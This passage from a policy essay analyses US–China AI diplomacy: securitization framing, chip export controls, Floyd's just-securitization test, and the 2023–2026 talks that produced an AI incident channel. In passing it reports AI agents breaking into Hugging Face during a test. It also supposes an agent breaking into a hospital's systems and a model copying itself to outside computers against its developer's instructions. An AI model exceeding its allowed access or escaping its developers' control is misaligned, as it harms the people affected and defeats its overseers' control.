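Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells reach a similar position from the American side. They would first frame AI as a risk rather than a threat, and over the long term treat it as a matter of normal politics. They admit this would require some trust between rivals and a standardized way of managing risk. Even agreeing on terms would take work, given the different meanings of "safety" that Guo and Zhang found. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also concede that constant talk of risk can make insecurity feel permanent and encourage people to police themselves.

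### Rivalry without the rhetoric

Talk of survival may be getting too much of the blame for the lack of agreements. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, calls for direct engagement with China on AI dangers. He also says he worked hard to keep the American lead and expects vigorous competition to continue, citing China's export controls on rare earths, which chipmakers need. Those controls would have done as much harm if Beijing had announced them in milder language.

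The bargaining model supports Sullivan. Language can change how much each government thinks it needs and how much it thinks is at stake, but not which country will be stronger in three years. If AI is about to shift power quickly, even two calm governments will doubt each other's promises. The superpowers also limited their missiles while still calling them a threat to survival. The premise is therefore too broad, because survival talk blocks only some compromises, chiefly those in which a government gives up the lead or accepts payment for a concession.

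### Who would defend the framing

Leicht argues in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that people wrongly describe AI's move into national security as inevitable. Nixon's switch from nuclear "superiority" to "sufficiency" shows how fast a president can change the official vocabulary.

But many people would lose from desecuritizing AI. Companies that have won defence contracts or fought off safety rules by warning about China will presumably continue those warnings.

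Institutions may be a harder obstacle to desecuritizing AI than lobbyists. Hansen notes that a securitized issue can become so embedded in an institution that nobody needs to justify treating it as a security matter any more. If every American official stopped calling AI a race, the export control offices would still have their staff, their rules and a backlog of licence applications. Secrecy makes this worse, because the public can't object to measures it doesn't know about.

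However, some of these interests conflict. Nvidia makes money by selling chips, and the Trump administration has already loosened its policy on some of them. So those who use the security framing can change it, but probably one issue at a time, and most easily where a powerful company wants them to.

### Whether relaxing is safe

A government that relaxes alone may be exploited by a rival that doesn't. In the earlier example of two countries that can race or hold back, the one that holds back alone does worst. An American president who believed Beijing was racing would be foolish to stop guarding the models.

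Détente suggests that states should change their language before relaxing their defenses. West Germany stayed in NATO throughout Ostpolitik, and Wæver thought in the 1980s that countries leaving their alliances unilaterally would damage détente. Washington could likewise stop describing AI as a fight for survival while companies continued to protect their models from theft. It could easily return to the old language if Beijing didn't respond, and it would loosen controls only in exchange for something.

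Keeping the security framing also has dangers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. A president has to weigh the risk of relaxing too early against the risk that security rhetoric will push a rival to race.

The other worry is that calm language may reduce urgency when the danger is real. According to Critical Legal Thinking, some critics of the Copenhagen School want governments to securitize climate change because they believe nothing else will mobilize enough resources. The same could be true of AI. If a system that nobody can control might be a year or two away, a patient discussion of trade-offs could finish too late.

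### Floyd's conditions for a just emergency

Rita Floyd's theory of just securitization, adapted from the ethics of war, offers a way to decide when an emergency is warranted. Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, gives five conditions for starting one:

1. **Just reason:** there is an objective threat, with a sufficiently high probability, to the survival or essential character of a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or individuals.
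2. **Just referent:** the thing to be protected meets basic human needs. A political order must also respect the needs of outsiders.
3. **Right intention:** those who declare the emergency sincerely mean to protect it.
4. **Proportionality:** they can expect to do more good than harm.
5. **Chance of success:** the emergency is more likely to work than less harmful alternatives.

Three more conditions apply to conduct. The measures must address only the threat in question, they must be effective while doing as little harm as possible, and the people who carry them out must respect certain human rights. Floyd also says that governments must end a just emergency when they have neutralized the threat, and an unjust one immediately. Ideally, they should announce the end in public, stop both the security language and the measures, and repair relations so that the emergency doesn't return. A public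 announcement is hard to reconcile with Hansen's point that nobody can remove a threat by declaring it gone, although dropping the measures at the same time would make the announcement more believable.

Floyd's conditions matter most for measures that reasonable people would normally find unacceptable because of the harm they do, such as sabotaging a foreign data centre. Refusing to sell a chip probably wouldn't be such a measure.

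Declaring an emergency to keep China from taking the lead in AI does poorly on this test. Being behind is an existential threat only if the leader can turn its lead into domination, which is doubtful. If racing also makes humans more likely to lose control of AI, the emergency could do more harm than good. A company that invokes China to get looser copyright rules fails the test of intention.

Uncontrollable AI is a better candidate. If the danger is as likely as some researchers think, it clearly threatens survival, and humanity is an easy referent to justify. But an American emergency might not succeed, since stopping only American companies might just move the work elsewhere. Success would therefore probably require Beijing's cooperation, which is hard to get while Washington treats China itself as the emergency. The worry about urgency is a good reason to stay alarmed about the technology,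 but a poor one for staying as alarmed about China.

Floyd's test still needs an estimate of how likely the danger is, and experts disagree about that. In the same symposium, the criminologist Ian Loader doubts that officials would use the test at all. People in an emergency often deny that they are securitizing anything, and they are usually too anxious to work through a list of principles. Floyd concedes that perhaps no real securitization has ever met all the conditions.

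### One sale under three framings

Suppose a Chinese hospital group wants to buy 5,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips to analyse medical scans.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." If H200s count as advanced, that position would rule out selling them even to a Chinese hospital.

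An official who thinks in terms of risk would ask where the chips might end up. The November rule partly takes this approach. According to Morrison Foerster, the risk of diversion is the stated reason for its new licence requirements for countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, and exporters must report sales to the American-owned customers it exempts. If officials treated chips as ordinary trade, they would ask about the price and whether American hospitals are waiting for the same product.

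| | Threat framing | Risk framing | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the sale strengthen an enemy? | Could the chips end up training a weapon or a dangerous model? | What does each side gain? |
| Answer to the hospital | No | Yes, if inspectors can confirm where the chips are | Yes, at the right price |
| Deals it allows | A truce in which both sides suspend controls because each can hurt the other | Sales with caps and inspections, which stop if chips go missing | Chips for rare earths, lower tariffs or a promise to buy other goods |
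| What it tends to miss | Sales that would do little harm | Many small sales that add up to a large military capability | Dangers that have no market price |

Governments can reach a truce even while framing AI as a threat. In NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), the analyst Amanda Hsiao describes a truce that followed several rounds of tariffs and export controls in 2025, once both governments recognized how much pain the other could still cause. Such a truce gives each side a reason to stop, but also a reason to find new ways of hurting the other before the next round.

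Risk framing allows the most useful deals for AI, because the two governments can negotiate a cap on chips or the number of inspections. Beijing may refuse inspections, however, since American inspectors in a Chinese data centre could learn a great deal besides the location of the chips. The Soviet Union objected to inspections in 1946 for a similar reason. Remote checks on a chip's location might be easier to accept, though a hospital using the chips would have to trust that the checks reported nothing else.

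Normal politics offers the widest choice of trades, but it could let a president give up something dangerous for a good price on soybeans. Congress seems to share this worry. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that congressional leaders have agreed to add three export control bills to the annual defence bill. One would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Washington still considers H200 sales case by case, so the hospital could apply. But unless the final law allows a waiver, the president could not offer Beijing Blackwell chips in any deal.

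## What the US–China talks on AI show

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI on and off since November 2023. Their talks have produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a published statement that humans should control nuclear weapons, but no limits on what either country may build. These results suggest that securitization has not taken AI out of bargaining altogether, and that a US president who can't offer Beijing better chips still has other things to discuss.

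### Three years of talks

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva the following May, but the two sides wanted to discuss different things. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion kept drifting to politics and trade. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the Chinese delegation wanted the United States to lift export controls.

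In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander doubt that this was a bargain. Each government already thought the restraint was wise, so they only had to negotiate when and where to announce it.

Interest in talks revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and would not be released publicly. Donald Trump visited Beijing in May. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue. Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody had signed anything four months later.

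Meanwhile, Bessent's language grew more alarming. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In early September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). This warning closely resembles Wæver's description of a security claim, in which survival comes first because other issues stop mattering without it.

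About two weeks later, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York for the first AI dialogue of Trump's second term. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the American side proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. That week, Trump told the United Nations that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his White House summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too.

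Two days after that post, both governments announced the incident channel. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) lists the channel seventh, after an item on drug enforcement and before one on two pandas for Zoo Atlanta. Under the same item, the governments establish an AI dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and schedule the next exchange for November.

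Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on remote access to chips took effect. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day, saying that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

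China's published account is much less detailed. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua attributes this to Xi alone and does not mention an agreement on military AI. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how such an agreement would work. Neither Xinhua nor Reuters mentions a dialogue session planned for November.

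American officials have previously described agreements that don't appear in Chinese texts. After the September summit, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's list from the same day uses the term "AI", as does Xinhua's account of Shenzhen.

### What they can negotiate

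The issues below run roughly from those on which the governments have gone furthest to those on which they have done least.

| Issue | In writing | What officials have said | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | An agreement to set up a channel (September 2026) | Each side should warn the other promptly | What counts as an incident, and who answers |
| Nuclear command | Statement on human control (November 2024) | Bessent's broader remark on military AI would cover it | How anyone would check |
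| Chip exports | Extension of a trade truce that covers some export controls | The H200 is the best chip China can buy | Access to anything better |
| Misuse by non-state actors | A general agreement to discuss AI risks | The two sides should share ways to keep models from such groups | What to do about models that anyone can download |
| Other military uses | Nothing | Bessent reports an agreement on human involvement | Whether Beijing would describe it the same way |
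| Limits on frontier development | Nothing | Bessent says the United States can't pause | Almost everything |

The incident channel is the most concrete result, but it is still an outline. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, much as OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A quick call could stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The company might also fail to tell its own government in time.

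Neither government wants terrorists and criminals to misuse AI, but Chinese companies' release practices complicate an agreement to prevent it. Most of them release their models openly, so keeping a dangerous one away from criminals could mean not releasing it. MacCarthy and Schonander think Beijing would see pressure to restrict open models as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry. Washington is also poorly placed to ask for such restrictions. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) notes that the Trump administration exempts Chinese open models from the framework it uses to vet American ones.

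Chip controls are already part of the bargaining, even though they are the most securitized part of American AI policy. After talks in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, Washington suspended a rule that had extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths. The rule affected companies that wanted AI chips, though it wasn't specific to them. In September 2026, Trump and Xi endorsed extending the Kuala Lumpur outcomes.

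The two sides are much further apart on chips. Xi's main requests in September included looser export controls, according to Roytburg. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Trump had taken a "very firm line", under which the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy. He also said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was building its own chips. Washington is therefore offering a chip Beijing doesn't much want while refusing the looser controls it asked for. The export control bills planned for the annual defence bill could make the US position harder to change, though lawmakers were still seeking Trump's approval in early December, according to *The Washington Sun*.

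### Why the bargaining stops there

The US–China talks suggest that calling an issue a matter of survival does not determine whether governments can negotiate over it. Nuclear command is one of the few issues with a written result, even though nuclear weapons threaten national survival more directly than chatbots do. Export controls have also been part of a trade, despite their national security justification.

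Difficulty of verification doesn't explain the pattern either. Both governments endorsed human control of launch decisions, though neither can easily check whether the other has handed such a decision to software. They still disagree over chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. Verification would matter far more for a limit on training new models, because secretly breaking it could bring a large advantage, but the two governments haven't got far enough in negotiating one for verification to have been the obstacle.

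Distrust is a better explanation. On 8 September, Bessent said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause." This is the reasoning of country A in the earlier example, which races because it expects B to race. If he meant it literally, a believable Chinese offer to hold back should change his answer. The Center for American Progress thinks such an offer might, but acknowledges that American policy might stay the same whatever China offered.

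In September, Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Even if China were trustworthy, that objection would remain unless the agreement left the American lead intact, and Beijing has little reason to accept such an agreement.

So far, the two governments have mostly agreed on things that do little to weaken either side's position in the competition over AI. Officials on both sides also distinguish security from competition. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". Before the September talks, Chinese state television called for a distinction between a "genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition". But the two governments disagree about chip controls, which Washington calls security policy and Beijing calls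 an attempt to hold China back.

In May, Bessent said the United States could hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). His reasoning fits "we must lead" better than "our survival is at stake." Nixon gave up the demand for superiority before he reached his agreement on missiles. Trump's officials are willing to talk but have not given up that demand.

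However, ordinary rivalry could set the same limits on what is negotiable. Companies and governments guard a valuable lead even when they don't think their survival depends on it. People who want more cooperation also oppose concessions on chips. Singer rejects any deal that would loosen chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and MacCarthy and Schonander reject exchanging better chips for limits on open models. Treating AI as a matter of survival probably makes concessions harder, but the talks don't show that Washington would make them otherwise.

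### Why the talks resumed

Officials kept calling AI a race and tightened chip controls while the talks were going on. At least three explanations are possible.

Officials may have begun a **partial desecuritization** of AI, treating some issues as routine while still describing others as emergencies. This would resemble the stabilization that Hansen describes. If so, official language should have become calmer before the talks and controls looser afterwards, at least on the issues under discussion.

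The best evidence for desecuritization is a speech on 10 November in which Bessent presented the AI dialogue alongside new boards for trade and investment (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). But his "nothing else would matter" warning came shortly before the September dialogue, and Washington tightened the chip rules days before Shenzhen. On 20 November he again said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. His tone seems to depend more on the occasion than on any lasting change in how he sees China. The incident channel resembles normal politics, but there is little sign that anyone had ever securitized incident reporting.

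**Shared fear of AI.** Both governments may have become frightened enough of AI to talk despite their rivalry. If so, talks should follow alarming events, focus on AI's dangers and continue even if trade relations worsen.

The timing fits fairly well. The May summit followed the announcement of Mythos, and the American proposal for an incident channel followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Singer also finds that Chinese researchers take extreme risks more seriously than they did in 2024. Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for such risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the results similar to his company's.

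If both governments were badly frightened, though, they would probably have done more. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. The governments may also fear different things. Bessent usually talks about terrorists and hackers getting hold of models, while Xi talks about keeping AI under human control. The two governments can discuss both risks, but one that worries mainly about terrorists has less reason to limit what its own laboratories build.

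One possible explanation is that the talks are ordinary summit diplomacy. When leaders meet, they often need agreements to announce, and AI is a prominent subject on which a vague promise commits them to little. If this is right, progress will come around summits, with little happening between them, and the people managing the wider relationship will run the talks.

Most of the record fits this explanation. The agreements of 2023 and 2024 also came from leaders' meetings, while the separate session in Geneva achieved little. In 2026, Trump and Xi had met three times by November and planned a fourth meeting, in Miami. Bessent and He Lifeng, who discussed AI, were also handling trade, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the two sets of talks together. Beijing had its own reasons to keep the meetings going. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s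 Visit to China* (2026) argues that Xi wanted to extend the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls.

The summits gave the two governments an occasion and a deadline to act, but they don't explain why the governments chose an incident channel over an easier gesture. That idea probably came from the frightening events of 2026. The concept of desecuritization adds little to this explanation.

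A collapse of the trade truce would be a good test of why the two countries are talking about AI. If officials kept answering the incident channel during a new tariff fight, that would be evidence of shared fear. If the AI dialogue ended with the truce, that would further strengthen the diplomatic explanation. The leaders may decide the truce's future in Miami in mid-December.

### What the dialogue should try to achieve

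MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want technical experts from both countries to hold regular discussions without negotiating. The experts would compare how they test models for a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of "parallel" action, in which neither government makes its precautions depend on the other's, from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. The experts could also discuss how to make open models more secure, but the United States would not use the talks to press China to restrict them. The talks would not cover export controls or Chinese access to American models.

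This plan needs very little trust, avoids repeating the Geneva argument over chips, and fits what the two governments have managed so far. In his November speech, Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. But parallel action can't help when each country would slow down only if the other did too, as in the earlier racing example. That requires a conditional promise, which MacCarthy and Schonander would rule out at least until after a long period of confidence-building.

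Some sceptics think even a modest exchange could backfire. Semafor quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, who doubts that China is a trustworthy partner and thinks talks would probably involve intellectual property theft. The disagreement doesn't follow party lines. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supports the dialogue because both countries face threats from AI.

Blumenthal's worry has some basis, because a detailed account of how to test a dangerous model can reveal what it does and how to misuse it. Singer's answer is to limit what each side shares. For example, American experts could explain how to organize a team that tries to make a model misbehave, without sharing the prompts that worked or specialized biological data. This seems adequate for general testing methods, and an incident channel can reveal even less. Protecting secrets while checking compliance with a limit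 on frontier development would be much harder.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to go beyond an exchange. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying that one goal should be AI safety agreements that would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", along with "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities." He would keep chips out of these talks and tighten chip controls to maintain the largest possible American lead.

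McGuire is right that the two governments can discuss safety while fighting over exports, since they did so in November. But it is less clear why Beijing would agree to constrain its AI development while Washington tries to widen its lead. Beijing might accept limits on a few dangerous capabilities that it wanted to restrict anyway, such as help with biological weapons. It would see a broader limit as another export control.

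The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to discuss slowing the most advanced AI development, which it calls "pacing the frontier". It cites a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies warned that AI might soon advance faster than people could understand or control it. The Center argues that pacing requires mutual self-interest, not trust. The Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power, and an uncontrollable American system could threaten its rule as well as American security.

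It proposed five results for the September talks:

1. an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
2. a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down;
3. a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
4. a joint declaration that both countries should publish their research on aligning and controlling AI;
5. a joint statement from Trump and Xi about losing control of AI.

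China's list of what the leaders agreed includes the channel and a date for another general exchange on AI, but no definition, working group on pacing or commitment to publish research. The second proposal may be the most useful one left, because Chinese state television had suggested the same distinction. If negotiators could agree on even one example, such as a model that copies itself to outside computers against its developer's instructions, a later promise to slow down could apply to that case.

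The fourth proposal is harder than the Center suggests. The Center argues that better ways to align and control AI don't give a country or company a lasting advantage, and that publishing them could make Chinese open models safer even if Beijing published nothing in return. That is a good argument for sharing ways to detect a model that deceives its developers. But methods that make a model follow instructions reliably also make it a better product and a better military system.
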